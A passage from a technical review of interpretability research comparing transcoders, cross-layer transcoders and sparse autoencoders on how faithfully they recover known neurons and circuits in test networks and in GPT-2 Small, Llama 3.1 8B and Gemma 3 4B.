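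For their main experiments, they chose the version with 8,192 neurons per layer and $K = 8$. About 3.5% of its neurons were dead, meaning they almost never activated. Sparsity made the model slightly worse at predicting text, but extra width could make up for this. According to a curve fitted to all 35 versions, reducing $K$ from 64 to 8 requires about 2.3 times as many neurons to reach the same loss.

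A transcoder with 8,192 features and eight active at a time could copy $V_{\text{in}}$ and $V_{\text{out}}$ exactly and have no error, so the columns of $V_{\text{out}}$ are a fair standard for the features it should recover. An ordinary MLP in an open model also has known features in one sense, namely its neurons, but many of them are active at once, so a sparse transcoder can't simply copy them.

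The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe each of 100 neurons from the texts that activated it most, then use the description to pick out other texts that activated it. Its accuracy was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss and 0.5 for guessing. Some neurons may still have several meanings. A transcoder that split such a neuron into two clean features would score lower on feature recovery, although a human reader might prefer those features.

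### Mean maximum cosine similarity

To score a transcoder, Korznikov and colleagues look for the learned vector closest to each true vector and average the results. With true vectors $u_1, \ldots, u_N$ and learned vectors $r_1, \ldots, r_D$, the mean maximum cosine similarity is

$$\text{MMCS} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{j}\, \cos(u_i, r_j)$$

Suppose the true vectors are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), and a transcoder has learned (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The first learned vector is the best match for both true vectors, with cosines of 0.8 and 0.6, so the MMCS is 0.7. The second learned vector is orthogonal to both true vectors, but this doesn't lower the score.

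*SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark for sparse autoencoders, uses a stricter score that pairs each learned vector with at most one true vector. In the example, the best pairing matches (0.8, 0.6, 0) with (1, 0, 0), which gives a cosine of 0.8. The other pair has a cosine of 0, so the average is 0.4. The benchmark also reports how many learned features match a true feature that no other learned feature matches.

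### Transcoders against sparse autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues trained a transcoder and a sparse autoencoder on the third of the model's five MLPs. Both had 8,192 features, and the autoencoder was trained to reconstruct the MLP's output. They repeated the comparison with different numbers of active features and with two variants of TopK. BatchTopK applies the limit on active features to a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more than others. Matryoshka training also requires smaller parts of the dictionary to reconstruct the output on their own. The table gives averages over three random seeds. The errors are squared errors relative to the size of the output, and the other columns are MMCS scores.

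| Setting | Transcoder error | Autoencoder error | Transcoder, keys | Transcoder, values | Autoencoder, values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, 8 active | 0.009 | 0.036 | 0.564 | 0.709 | 0.464 |
| TopK, 4 active | 0.024 | 0.068 | 0.493 | 0.661 | 0.378 |
| TopK, 16 active | 0.007 | 0.025 | 0.593 | 0.720 | 0.469 |
| BatchTopK, 8 active | 0.010 | 0.045 | 0.564 | 0.701 | 0.411 |
| Matryoshka, 8 active | 0.036 | 0.053 | 0.422 | 0.559 | 0.365 |

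The transcoder was better on every measure in every setting. The MMCS scores hardly varied between seeds, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0002, but because MMCS is an average, runs with similar scores could have recovered different neurons.

Lower error only partly explains the transcoder's higher scores. The transcoder with four active features and the autoencoder with 16 had nearly the same error, about 0.024, but the transcoder scored 0.661 for values and the autoencoder 0.469. The Matryoshka transcoder and the ordinary autoencoder with eight active features also had the same error as each other, but the transcoder scored 0.559 and the autoencoder 0.464.

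Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method has to reproduce. An autoencoder can rebuild the outputs from vectors that the layer doesn't use, but a transcoder also has to produce the right output for each input, which rules out many such solutions. They find the difference surprising because the autoencoder seems to have the easier task, since its input is its target and every target is a sum of a few fixed vectors.

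At least part of the gap has a simpler explanation. The autoencoder has to work out which eight of 8,192 overlapping vectors were added together, and this may be impossible to do exactly with only one matrix and a TopK step. The transcoder reads the same input as the original layer, which itself chooses its neurons by applying one matrix and then TopK. Korznikov and colleagues reply that the transcoder also does better when its selection rule differs from the layer's, as with four or 16 active features. But all the variants apply a matrix to the same input and keep the largest results. The test network resembles a transcoder much more than a language model's MLP does, so the size of the transcoder's lead may not carry over to language models.

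This resemblance makes the transcoder's absolute scores more informative than its lead. An exact solution existed, and training reached an error below 1%, yet the average match for values was 0.709, which corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. By a hand calculation, the best match among 8,192 random directions in 256 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.24, so 0.709 is well above chance but far from an exact match. Dead neurons explain little of the shortfall, because 3.5% of neurons at chance level would lower the average by less than 0.03.

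Very different outcomes can also produce a similar average. Every neuron might have a match of about 0.7, or the transcoder might have recovered six neurons in ten perfectly and almost nothing of the others. The second outcome would be much better for someone tracing a circuit, provided they could tell which features to trust.

The score is also limited because it treats keys and values separately. If one transcoder feature read the key of neuron 1 but wrote the value of neuron 2, and another did the reverse, the key and value scores would both be a perfect 1, although each feature would compute something that no neuron does. The transcoder's low error rules out widespread swaps of this kind, but a stricter test would require the same feature to match both the key and the value of the same neuron.

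### Neuron features and the compressed MLP

Shabalin and Piotrowski apply this stricter test in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. They call a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder both have high cosine similarity with the same neuron of the original MLP. Their threshold is usually 0.6 or 0.7.

Comparing encoders takes an extra step in models such as Google's Gemma, whose neurons have two input vectors each, $w_{\text{gate}}$ and $w_{\text{up}}$. With $g = w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x$ and $u = w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$, the neuron's activation is $\sigma(g)\,u$, where $\sigma$ is a smooth relative of ReLU. When $g$ is large and positive, this is close to the product

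$$g\,u = \tfrac{1}{4}\left[(u+g)^2 - (u-g)^2\right]$$

A neuron's activation is therefore most positive when $x$ lines up with the sum of the two vectors and most negative when it lines up with their difference. Shabalin and Piotrowski treat each neuron as two features, one for each sign, and compare a transcoder's encoders with both directions.

They used the same criterion to measure how well one MLP can recover the neurons of another. They took an MLP with 10,240 neurons from layer 17 of Gemma 3 4B and trained new MLPs of the same design, called students, to reproduce its outputs on about 330 million tokens of text. One student had as many neurons as the original, and the others had half, a quarter and an eighth as many. The students had no sparsity penalty. The table shows how many original neurons had a match in each student with both similarities above 0.7. The last two columns are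 calculated from the percentages.

| Neurons in the student | Original neurons recovered | Approximate number | Relative to the student's size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,240 | 72.6% | 7,400 | 73% |
| 5,120 | 28.2% | 2,900 | 56% |
| 2,560 | 6.3% | 650 | 25% |
| 1,280 | 0.9% | 90 | 7% |

The share of recovered neurons had to fall somewhat, because a student with half as many neurons as the original network can hardly copy more than half of them. But the last column falls too, so the smaller students also used a smaller share of their capacity for copies. From the largest student to the smallest, the share of recovered neurons fell by a factor of 80, while the unexplained variance in the output rose less than sevenfold, from 0.023 to 0.152. The smallest student therefore still reproduced about 85% of the variance, although it recovered almost none of the original neurons.

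The equal-sized student could have matched the original exactly, and it had no sparsity penalty to favor a different solution, yet it missed more than a quarter of the neurons. With a threshold of 0.9, it missed almost half. In the absolute-value and Boolean networks, the penalty on active features favored a wrong solution. Here training didn't reach the exact solution, so recovery can be incomplete even when the objective isn't misleading. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) reports a similar gap for whole networks. Students with the same architecture as their teacher didn't necessarily learn its features, even when both started from the same initial weights.

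The students mostly recovered the neurons that contribute the most. Shabalin and Piotrowski measured each neuron's activation energy, the average square of its activation, which varied by four orders of magnitude across the layer. A randomly chosen recovered neuron had higher energy than a randomly chosen missed one 73% of the time in the largest student and 94% in the smallest. Leaving out a weak or rarely active neuron adds little to the average error, which helps explain how a student can have a low error without the right neurons. The omission could still matter for a circuit, because a rarely active neuron may be crucial on the few inputs where it activates.

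A student can also reproduce a neuron's effect on the layer's output without having a matching neuron. For each original neuron, Shabalin and Piotrowski took the tokens on which it was among the 32 most active neurons and measured how much further the layer's output moved along its output direction than on other tokens. They counted the neuron as represented if the student preserved at least 70% of this difference. In the student with 2,560 neurons, about 7% of the original neurons were represented without a match in the weights, while 9% had a match under a more lenient threshold. The measure is not very selective. The student's activations predicted those of the unmatched but represented neurons with an $R^2$ of 0.62, and those of neurons that failed both tests with an $R^2$ of 0.53.

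One of the unmatched neurons, number 4300, activates on an opening bracket before an aside. No student neuron resembles it. The student does have a neuron that activates on brackets before citations, but it writes in a different direction and strongly opposes the original neuron's effect. Other student neurons, chiefly ones for dashes, commas and digits, outweigh it and produce the effect. Someone who matched the two networks by what their neurons respond to would choose the bracket neuron and be wrong about how the student produces the effect.

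In a related experiment on their own model, Korznikov and colleagues compressed one MLP with 8,192 sparse neurons into a student MLP with 1,024 dense ones, with a relative error of 0.078. They then examined which student neurons were active together with each original neuron. About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the activity that accompanied a typical original neuron. Each student neuron drew on about 150 original neurons, often with unrelated meanings. Its weight vectors were roughly a blend of those neurons' weight vectors, with a cosine similarity of 0.60 to their weighted average, compared with 0.15 for a shuffled control.

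The compressed layer would make a good test network for transcoders because it has the superposition that the sparse model lacks, and the sparse layer it came from is known. The test would be whether a transcoder trained on the compressed layer recovers the 8,192 original neurons. Partial recovery would be hard to interpret, because the compression may already have lost some neurons, as happened with the Gemma students. A tester would first have to check which neurons the compressed layer still represents.

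### Low error on synthetic data

Tests on artificial data show the same gap between reconstruction error and feature recovery. In these tests, researchers generate vectors directly, without a network, as sparse sums of known directions. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), by the team behind the sparse language model and several colleagues, used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Three kinds of autoencoder explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. A TopK autoencoder recovered nearly all of them in one of the settings, so the task was possible.

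How often a feature occurs seems to strongly affect whether it is recovered. Shi and colleagues describe a test in which a few features were common and most were rare, as in natural text. Autoencoders explained up to 71% of the variance but recovered 7% to 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most frequent. Other designs recovered up to 43%. These results concern autoencoders, and transcoders can do better, as they did on the sparse language model. But the Gemma students, which were also trained to map inputs to outputs, favoured the most active neurons too.

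### A matching direction that never activates

All these scores compare vectors, so they can miss a learned feature's failure to activate on the right inputs. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) examined this problem for sparse autoencoders on a small synthetic model. The model is trained to compress 32 features into 8 dimensions and then reconstruct them. It represented 22 features well and did not represent the 10 least important ones. Bal trained autoencoders with 128 features each on the 8-dimensional vectors and counted a true feature as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some decoder vector was at least 0.90.

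He then tested each match by intervention. He gave the model inputs containing only that feature, set the matching autoencoder feature to zero and ran the result through the rest of the model. If the match is real, the model's output for that feature should drop sharply and the other outputs should hardly change. He divided the change in that feature's output by the average change in the other outputs. The median ratio was about 169 for an autoencoder with four active features and zero for one with 13, a deliberately poor choice.

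The zero arose because, in 17 of 22 cases (77%), the matching feature never activated when the true feature was present, so switching it off changed nothing. The 77% is a share of all 22 best matches, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of the features that had passed the 0.90 threshold, which only one of the 17 had.

A second run, with stricter control of numerical rounding, gives a better estimate. In the good autoencoder, all 22 features passed the threshold and 2 of their matches never activated. In the poor one, 18 passed and 3 of their matches never activated. In the earlier runs, at the same nominal settings, only about a tenth of the features passed in the poor autoencoder. Bal explains that the new procedure leads to different weights, but the percentages are rough because the result changed so much and the second run used only one seed.

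The silent matches in the good autoencoder had similarities above 0.999 because the model stored some pairs of features in exactly opposite directions along one axis. This causes little interference if the two features rarely occur together. The autoencoder learned one feature for such an axis. Since that feature's activations can't be negative, it responds to only one member of the pair, but a similarity measure that ignores the sign counts it as a match for both.

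Korznikov and colleagues' score would avoid this mistake because it keeps the sign and would count the second match as −1. The pairing in *SynthSAEBench* ignores the sign but would also avoid it, because each learned feature counts only once. Neither precaution helps when a feature has the right direction and sign but TopK keeps selecting other features instead. Bal found one such feature in the poor autoencoder, and whether it counted as silent depended on rounding differences between versions of the same software.

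He also found that a feature can fail one causal test and pass another. Switching off one silent match had no effect, but forcing it to a negative value strongly and specifically raised the output for the missing feature. An intervention that pushes a feature to an unnatural value can therefore succeed even if the feature plays no part in the normal computation.

Bal ran the same audit on a published autoencoder for GPT-2, using 83 concepts he had described through example sentences. Only 7 concepts had a match above a lower threshold of 0.5, and one of these matches never activated. Seven matches are too few to estimate a rate, and Bal could only guess the true directions from the sentences.

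*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) therefore scores directions and activations separately on synthetic data. The activation score measures how well a learned feature's activity matches the presence of its true feature. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which the two scores were highest at different levels of sparsity, so tuning an autoencoder for accurate directions can make its activations less accurate.

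No such score exists yet for the transcoders of the sparse language model. Their encoders matched the true keys less closely than their decoders matched the true values (0.564 against 0.709 in the main setting), so the features may write the right output but activate on some wrong tokens. This would be easy to check, because the eight neurons active on each token can be read directly from the model.

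### From features to circuits

Korznikov and colleagues also looked for circuits in the sparse language model, using the model's own neurons. On the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model gives "eat" a probability of 98%. They ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and added them to a circuit step by step. They evaluated the circuit with two ratios. Faithfulness is the probability of "eat" with only the circuit's neurons active, divided by the normal probability. Completeness is the same ratio with only the circuit's neurons switched off, so a lower value is better.

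A circuit of 11 neurons out of about 41,000 had a faithfulness of 0.96 and a completeness of 0.20. Some of its neurons in the first layer respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers respond to hunger and to the character's name, and neurons in the last three layers promote "eat". Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. Across 16 prompts, the median circuit needed 12 neurons to reach a faithfulness of 0.95, though 50 neurons were not enough for one prompt.

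Even with every neuron known, these circuits don't establish the algorithm. On a prompt that ends in "mirror", three neurons were enough to keep 96% of the probability, but switching off those three still left about 90% of it. Neurons outside the three-neuron circuit can evidently do the same job. The circuits also show which neurons matter, but not how the attention heads move information between them.

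The researchers did not compare any of these circuits with one made of transcoder features. They trained their transcoders on a single layer, which is enough to measure matching vectors but not to see how features connect. To make the comparison, someone would train PLTs and a CLT on all five layers, build attribution graphs for the same 16 prompts and look for the known neurons in them.

A good first test would be to remove the hunger neuron's contribution to the residual stream in both the original and replacement models and compare the effects on "eat" and on the later neurons. If a CLT wrote "eat" directly from features in the first layer, removing the contribution would have too little effect, as in the Boolean network. A PLT could instead fail by spreading the neuron's role over several features that each match it only partly. An average similarity of 0.7 is compatible with either result.

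## Mechanisms already reverse-engineered in language models

Researchers have worked out parts of how some language models compare years, add numbers and decide where to break a line. These mechanisms give a more realistic test than a toy network because the model learned them in ordinary training, alongside everything else it does. But as with modular addition, the known answer is a research finding and may be incomplete.

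### How GPT-2 Small predicts a later year

A sentence that begins "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" should continue with a number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, studied how GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model from OpenAI, completes such sentences. Across 10,000 of them, the total probability the model gave to later years exceeded the total for all other years by an average of 81.7 percentage points, out of a possible 100.

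To find the parts responsible, they gave selected parts of the model the signals those parts would receive if the start year ended in 01. A part that normally favours years above 32 then favours years above 1, so the model's answers get worse. They restricted the change to chosen paths to separate a part's direct effect on the output from its effect through later layers. They found that a few attention heads copy the start year to the end of the sentence, where the last four MLPs, numbered 8 to 11, turn it into a preference for later years. The probability difference was still 72.7% when only this circuit received the true start year, and it fell to −36.6% when everything except the circuit received it.

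The four MLPs depend on one another. Disturbing the direct effect of MLP 10 on the output reduced performance by 56%, compared with 28% for MLP 9 and 14% for MLP 8. MLP 8 mattered more through its effect on the later MLPs, and disturbing that effect reduced performance by 39%.

Only a small share of MLP 10's 3,072 neurons contribute much, and no single neuron computes greater-than. Hanna and colleagues point out that none could. A neuron writes a fixed vector scaled by its activation, so its direct effect on the score of a candidate year $z$ after a start year $y$ is

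$$H(y, z) = a(y)\,(d \cdot u_z)$$

where $a(y)$ is the neuron's activation, $d$ is the vector it writes, and $u_z$ is the vector the model uses to compute the logit for $z$. A different start year can strengthen, weaken or reverse the pattern over candidate years, but it can't move the year at which suppression turns into promotion. Greater-than needs that point to move with the start year, so it takes several neurons. The ten most important neurons in MLP 10, added together, produced a rough version of it.

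Start years lie in order along a curve in the model's internal vectors, but removing the dimensions that show this order hardly affected performance, so the order is weak evidence of a general grasp of number. Hanna and colleagues don't rule out that the MLPs simply look up a memorised set of later years for each start year. A transcoder that finds lookup features for this task could therefore be right.

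### A transcoder for one layer

In 2024, Dunefsky and colleagues applied a per-layer transcoder to MLP 10. On a single prompt, the most important transcoder features received their input through head 1 of layer 9, one of the heads in the 2023 circuit.

They then ran 100 prompts, one for each two-digit start year, and picked the features whose activations varied most. Using only the weights, they traced these back through the same head to first-layer features and checked which vocabulary words would activate the first-layer features most. Two-digit numbers were among the top words, although they make up only 100 of the vocabulary's more than 50,000 entries. This is good evidence that the transcoder found the right input, since the weights don't depend on the test prompts.

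The features activate on start years in a certain range and promote the years that follow. This resembles the 2023 account, in which each neuron promotes or suppresses certain years and the sum approximates greater-than. Dunefsky and colleagues kept only the top features, or only the top neurons, and set the rest of the layer to zero. With fewer than 24 units, features performed better than neurons. Adding the 24th feature, which promoted all years about equally, caused a sharp drop in performance, and even the whole transcoder did not recover the original model's full performance.

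This comparison covers only the effect on the output, so it doesn't show whether the features reach the answer in the same way as the neurons. The transcoder also replaced only one of the four MLPs, so the comparison couldn't show whether the steps between the MLPs are preserved.

### Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder

In *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire later tried the task with a CLT covering all 12 layers. The CLT had 49,152 features per layer, 589,824 in all, and was trained on 100 million tokens of web text. It had an L0 of 79, and the replacement model reached 59% token accuracy.

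Goodfire built an attribution graph for one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". In the graph, influence flowed from the start year to the end of the prompt, as in the 2023 circuit. For each of the ten most likely next tokens, Goodfire took the 16 features with the most influence. It then ran about 100 prompts with different start years and drew a heatmap for each feature, with start years as rows and candidate years as columns. The heatmaps use the formula above, with $d$ replaced by the sum of all the feature's decoder vectors, because a CLT feature writes to several layers.

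The write-up describes nine hand-picked features. The table shows eight of them; the ninth, number 456115, promotes multiples of 5. The layers in the table are calculated from the feature numbers, assuming Goodfire numbered the features consecutively through the layers, starting at layer 0. The calculation puts feature 425104 in layer 8, which matches the only layer the write-up gives.

| Feature | Layer | Start years that activate it | Effect on candidate years |
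|---|---|---|---|
| 425104 | 8 | nearly all, with little variation | promotes years above about 12, especially above 60 |
| 407684 | 8 | nearly all, with little variation | suppresses years below about 15, promotes later ones |
| 451291 | 9 | many, but not all | mostly promotes years above 39 |
| 461858 | 9 | 6 to 14 | promotes 10 to 30, suppresses later years |
| 349410 | 7 | 11 only | promotes years around 11 |
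| 402486 | 8 | below 27 | promotes low years, suppresses high ones |
| 399423 | 8 | odd years | promotes even years, suppresses odd ones |
| 475549 | 9 | mostly years ending in 1 | promotes years ending in 2 |

The first three are closest to the known neurons because they favour large years over small ones. Goodfire also counts the column-like structure of the heatmaps as a similarity. That is weak evidence, since the formula gives every neuron and feature a heatmap whose rows are all multiples of one pattern.

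The differences from the 2023 results are easier to see. Some of the most influential features hardly respond to the start year. Feature 425104, for example, promotes 62 even when the start year is 1790. Others respond to a very narrow range of start years, and Goodfire says these look more like special-case lookups than the neurons do. Feature 402486, ranked 14th of 137 by influence, works against the task by favouring small years. The parity feature has no clear counterpart in the 2023 results. In ordinary text, it activates most strongly before the second half of a contrasting pair, as in "pros and cons", and Goodfire interprets it as a general feature for opposites.

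### Which of these features are errors

Checking whether a single feature looks like greater-than is a poor test of whether it belongs to a correct circuit. In a made-up version of the task with candidate years 1 to 4 and a start year of 2, the correct output is 0 for years 1 and 2, and 1 for years 3 and 4. The table gives two ways to produce this output.

| Feature | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
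|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Start year is at least 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Start year is at least 2 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Sum of these three** | **0** | **0** | **1** | **1** |
| **Lookup feature for start year 2** | **0** | **0** | **1** | **1** |

The solution with three features needs one that ignores the start year, so a feature like 425104 could be a legitimate part of a greater-than circuit. The other solution uses only lookups. Both work for any start year, but with a start year of 50 the threshold solution has 51 active features and the lookup solution still has one. A sparsity penalty therefore favours the lookups, for the same reason as in the Boolean network. This is some reason to suspect that the CLT created its narrow features itself, but they may be faithful if GPT-2 Small also uses a lookup table.

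Feature 349410 is also an incomplete lookup. It promotes years around 11 rather than all years above 11, and in ordinary text it activates before many numbers below 30, in timestamps, dates and forum posts. Goodfire noticed the same kind of discrepancy for feature 425104. In ordinary text it activates before the larger years in a sequence, including one in Roman numerals, but in the test prompts its activation barely changes with the start year. These observations may be compatible, because the correct completion of every test prompt is a later year, so a feature that detects when a later year is due would be active on all of them.

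Goodfire offers other explanations. Logit attribution, the calculation behind the heatmaps, leaves out the effects a feature has through other features. Researchers developed it for ordinary transformers, and it may not suit CLT features that write to several layers. Goodfire also selected all the features using one prompt, whereas Hanna and colleagues combined results from many. Using more prompts might remove irrelevant features from the circuit.

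The choice of prompt could explain much of the pattern. A narrow feature could be included only if it was active for 1711, so the narrow features in the table all respond to 11. Similar features for other start years may exist, as Goodfire suspects, but they couldn't be selected this way. Ranking by influence on one prompt also allows features that are always active. Dunefsky and colleagues ranked features by how much they varied between prompts, which excludes such features. The two studies could therefore have reported different features even if their transcoders had learned the same ones.

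The heatmaps also can't show whether the CLT skips a step in the original model's computation. All nine features are in layers 7 to 9, while the MLP with the largest direct effect in the original model is MLP 10. A CLT feature in layer 8 can write part of MLP 10's output, which would skip a step if MLP 10 needs the results of MLPs 8 and 9. Hanna and colleagues' experiments suggest that it does. But nine hand-picked features can't establish that the CLT has skipped anything, since other features in layers 10 and 11 may matter just as much.

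Goodfire reports no experiment that removes features. Adding up the heatmaps of all the selected features would show whether together they form the same triangular pattern as the ten neurons. Cutting the connection between MLP 8 and the later MLPs, as in the Boolean network, would show whether the CLT preserves the dependence between them.

### Addition in Llama 3.1 8B

Addition is the best match so far. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined how Meta's Llama 3.1 8B completes prompts such as "18+4=". They trained a method to find a small set of directions in the residual stream that carries the sum. Copying the contents of these directions from one prompt into another had to change the second prompt's answer to the first prompt's sum. At the end of the prompt, the sum appears in the output of the MLP at layer 18.

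They then looked for neurons in that MLP that write mainly into these directions. For a neuron with output vector $d$, the score is

$$\omega = \frac{\|R\,d\|}{\|d\|}$$

where $R$ projects a vector onto the directions for the sum. A score of 1 means that the neuron writes nowhere else. With a threshold of 0.4, 28 neurons qualified, about 0.2% of the layer.

Each group of neurons computes the sum modulo a different period (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100), much as small networks do modular addition. For 18 + 4, the group with period 5 gives 2, the remainder when 22 is divided by 5, and the group with period 2 indicates that the sum is even. When Feucht and colleagues switched off the two neurons with period 2, the model's probabilities shifted towards neighbouring numbers of the wrong parity. The same neurons also help to answer "what month is six months after August?". The model computes 6 + 8 =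 14 and later converts 14 to February.

Setting the 28 neurons to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 94.6% to 24.1%. Keeping them and setting all the layer's other neurons to zero reduced it to 86.4%. Most errors in the second test involved large numbers, and Feucht and colleagues think their threshold, which they chose by eye, excluded some neurons with long periods.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* checks how three transcoders represent this mechanism. Shabalin and Piotrowski selected features using the same score, directions and threshold as for the neurons, which gave 50, 48 and 87 features. The 87 came from a published transcoder with 131,072 features. Of these 87, 63 had decoders that matched one of the 28 neurons with a cosine similarity above 0.7. The other 24 matched less well and had dissimilar encoders.

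The closely matched features also activated similarly to their neurons, with an average correlation of 0.78 across all pairs of numbers from 1 to 99. Only 10 of the 24 weakly aligned features activated on addition prompts. Those 10 had some periodic structure, but none matched a single neuron well.

To test whether the features matter, Shabalin and Piotrowski subtracted what each one contributes from the output of the original MLP.

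| Removed from the original model | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 28 known neurons | 23.6% |
| All 87 selected features | 30.6% |
| The 63 closely aligned features | 75.2% |
| The 24 weakly aligned features | no noticeable change |

Removing all the chosen features hurts addition almost as much as removing the neurons, but this partly follows from how the features were chosen. Any transcoder that reproduces the layer's output must also reproduce the part that carries the sum. The features that write most strongly into the directions carrying the sum supply most of that part, so removing them should hurt addition whether or not they compute the sum in the right way. The similarity of weights and activations is better evidence that the transcoder has recovered the mechanism.

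Removing the 63 features lowers performance by 19 percentage points and removing the 24 weakly aligned ones has no effect, yet removing both groups lowers it by 64 points. Shabalin and Piotrowski regard the weakly aligned features as artifacts of incomplete training, but that doesn't explain why removing both groups has a so much larger effect. One possible explanation is redundancy: the weaker group may carry a faint copy of the sum that the model needs only when the stronger group is gone. If so, the weakly aligned features contain some real information about the sum, even if they represent it poorly.

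### Line breaks

The same paper looks at a mechanism that helps a model break lines of text at a fixed width. Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had described features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are most active at particular character positions in a line, such as around the 40th character. Together, these features let the model track how much of the line it has used.

Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such features in another model, Gemma 3 4B. They wrapped passages from *Pride and Prejudice* into lines of 30 to 80 characters and recorded how often each transcoder feature was active at each position. Of the eight features with the clearest peaks at layer 20, seven followed the curve of a single neuron. Most of the seven also met the weight-based definition of a neuron feature, but one resembled its neuron only in its activation pattern. The eighth feature had a less distinct peak, and the curves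 of 462 neurons correlated with its curve above 0.7, so a similar curve alone means little for a feature that broad.

The seven-in-eight figure applies only to the cleanest cases in one layer. Across all 34 layers, 142 features passed a loose test for having a peak, and only 27 of them (19%) closely matched a neuron. It is also unclear how much these features contribute to line breaks in Gemma. Switching off neurons in the layers around 20 only slightly reduced the model's accuracy at predicting line breaks, and the directions that carry the position had a stronger causal effect in the first few layers. The test compares features with neurons in Gemma, but it doesn't compare a circuit with a known one, because researchers worked out the mechanism in a different model, Haiku.

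### Why addition matched better than greater-than

The transcoder for Llama learned units that look and act much like the known neurons, while Goodfire's cross-layer transcoder (CLT) learned a mixture of plausible and puzzling features. The tests differ in too many ways to show whether CLTs are less faithful than per-layer transcoders.

| Test | Replacement | How researchers chose the features | Basis for comparison | Intervention |
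|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than, Dunefsky and colleagues | transcoder for one MLP of GPT-2 Small | variation over 100 prompts | effect on the output | kept only the top features |
| Greater-than, Goodfire | CLT for all of GPT-2 Small | influence on one prompt | heatmaps, by eye | none reported |
| Addition, Shabalin and Piotrowski | transcoders for one MLP of Llama 3.1 8B | writing into the known directions | weights and activations | removed features |
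| Line breaks, Shabalin and Piotrowski | transcoder for one MLP of Gemma 3 4B | clear peaks over character position | activation curves and weights | none reported for features |

The choice of features probably matters most. Shabalin and Piotrowski used the known answer to select features, so every one wrote to the right place. This fairly tests whether the transcoder contains the mechanism, but someone studying an unknown mechanism wouldn't have those directions to search with. Goodfire worked more like that person, starting from a prompt and following the graph, so its result shows what a researcher would see, including any irrelevant features. A CLT could contain good copies of the greater-than neurons that this procedure missed, and Goodfire didn't compare the features' weights with those of the neurons.

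The mechanisms also differ in how easy they are to copy. The addition neurons are in one MLP, where 28 of them produce most of the MLP's effect on the answer, and groups with different periods write in perpendicular directions. Greater-than uses many neurons in each of four MLPs. A per-layer transcoder can devote a feature to each addition neuron, but a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) feature that writes to MLPs 8 to 11 at once can't match the whole effect of any single neuron. Even a faithful CLT would differ from the 2023 description if several layers share the computation.

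Finally, the addition mechanism is better understood than the greater-than mechanism. For addition, Feucht and colleagues tested the model with the relevant neurons removed and with little else in the layer kept, and they identified what each group of neurons computes. For greater-than, Hanna and colleagues established which MLPs matter but not what algorithm they follow. A feature with no counterpart in the known mechanism is therefore harder to judge in GPT-2 Small. Goodfire's parity feature might be an artifact, or it might be something Hanna and colleagues didn't look for. Testing the original model could provide a first clue. If GPT-2 Small uses parity here, it should favour even end years more after odd start years than after even ones. If it doesn't, either the feature is wrong or other features cancel its effect.

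When used as a reference, even a complete account in terms of neurons is biased towards methods that return neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski found a case where this bias could mislead. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three neurons at layer 22 that each respond to several unrelated things. The transcoder has features for "red" that combine two to four neurons and are easier to understand. A score based on matching single neurons would count these features as failures. Whether the model uses "red" as a single unit depends on whether later layers respond to the combination or to each neuron separately.

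A cleaner comparison would train a per-layer transcoder and a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) on the same model and data, then trace both addition and greater-than with each. Researchers would choose features both by following attribution graphs over many prompts and by using the known directions. They would also change the model's own signals, not just remove features. For addition, they could set the period-2 part of the sum to the wrong parity just after layer 18 and see whether the replacement model's answers shift towards neighbouring numbers as the original's do. For greater-than, they could replace the start year at the input to MLP 10 while leaving it unchanged in earlier layers. A CLT that had already computed MLP 10's output from layer 8 would not respond to that change.

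## How far the toy results carry over to large models

Nobody seems to have run such a comparison, so the evidence from large models is indirect. If CLTs skip steps in language models as one did in the Boolean network, this should be detectable even where the true circuit is unknown. A CLT should have more active features in early layers than PLTs do, because its early features replace later ones, and its attribution graphs should rely heavily on those early features. It should lack some intermediate features that the model uses. It should also fail to respond when someone changes an intermediate result in a way that changes the model's answer. Researchers have found some evidence of each of these signs except the last, which would be the most convincing.

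### Active features and attribution by layer

In *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, Lange and colleagues also looked at two language models. They trained a CLT and PLTs on GPT-2 Small using 100 million tokens of web text, with about 10,000 features per layer and a target of 12 to 15 active features per layer. In the CLT, layer 0 often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, and the last layers had especially few. The PLTs had similar numbers of active features in every layer.

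The PLTs were a control for the possibility that some layers need more features simply because their outputs are more complicated. If so, PLTs should show the same unevenness. Researchers usually train PLTs one layer at a time, but Lange and colleagues trained all the layers together on the sum of their losses, as they did with the CLT. The main remaining difference was that CLT features could write to later layers.

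The uneven profile fits the theory that CLTs skip steps, but cross-layer superposition would also be a legitimate reason for features to move to earlier layers. It is less clear why it would move so many to layer 0, though later layers may keep amplifying basic information such as token identity.

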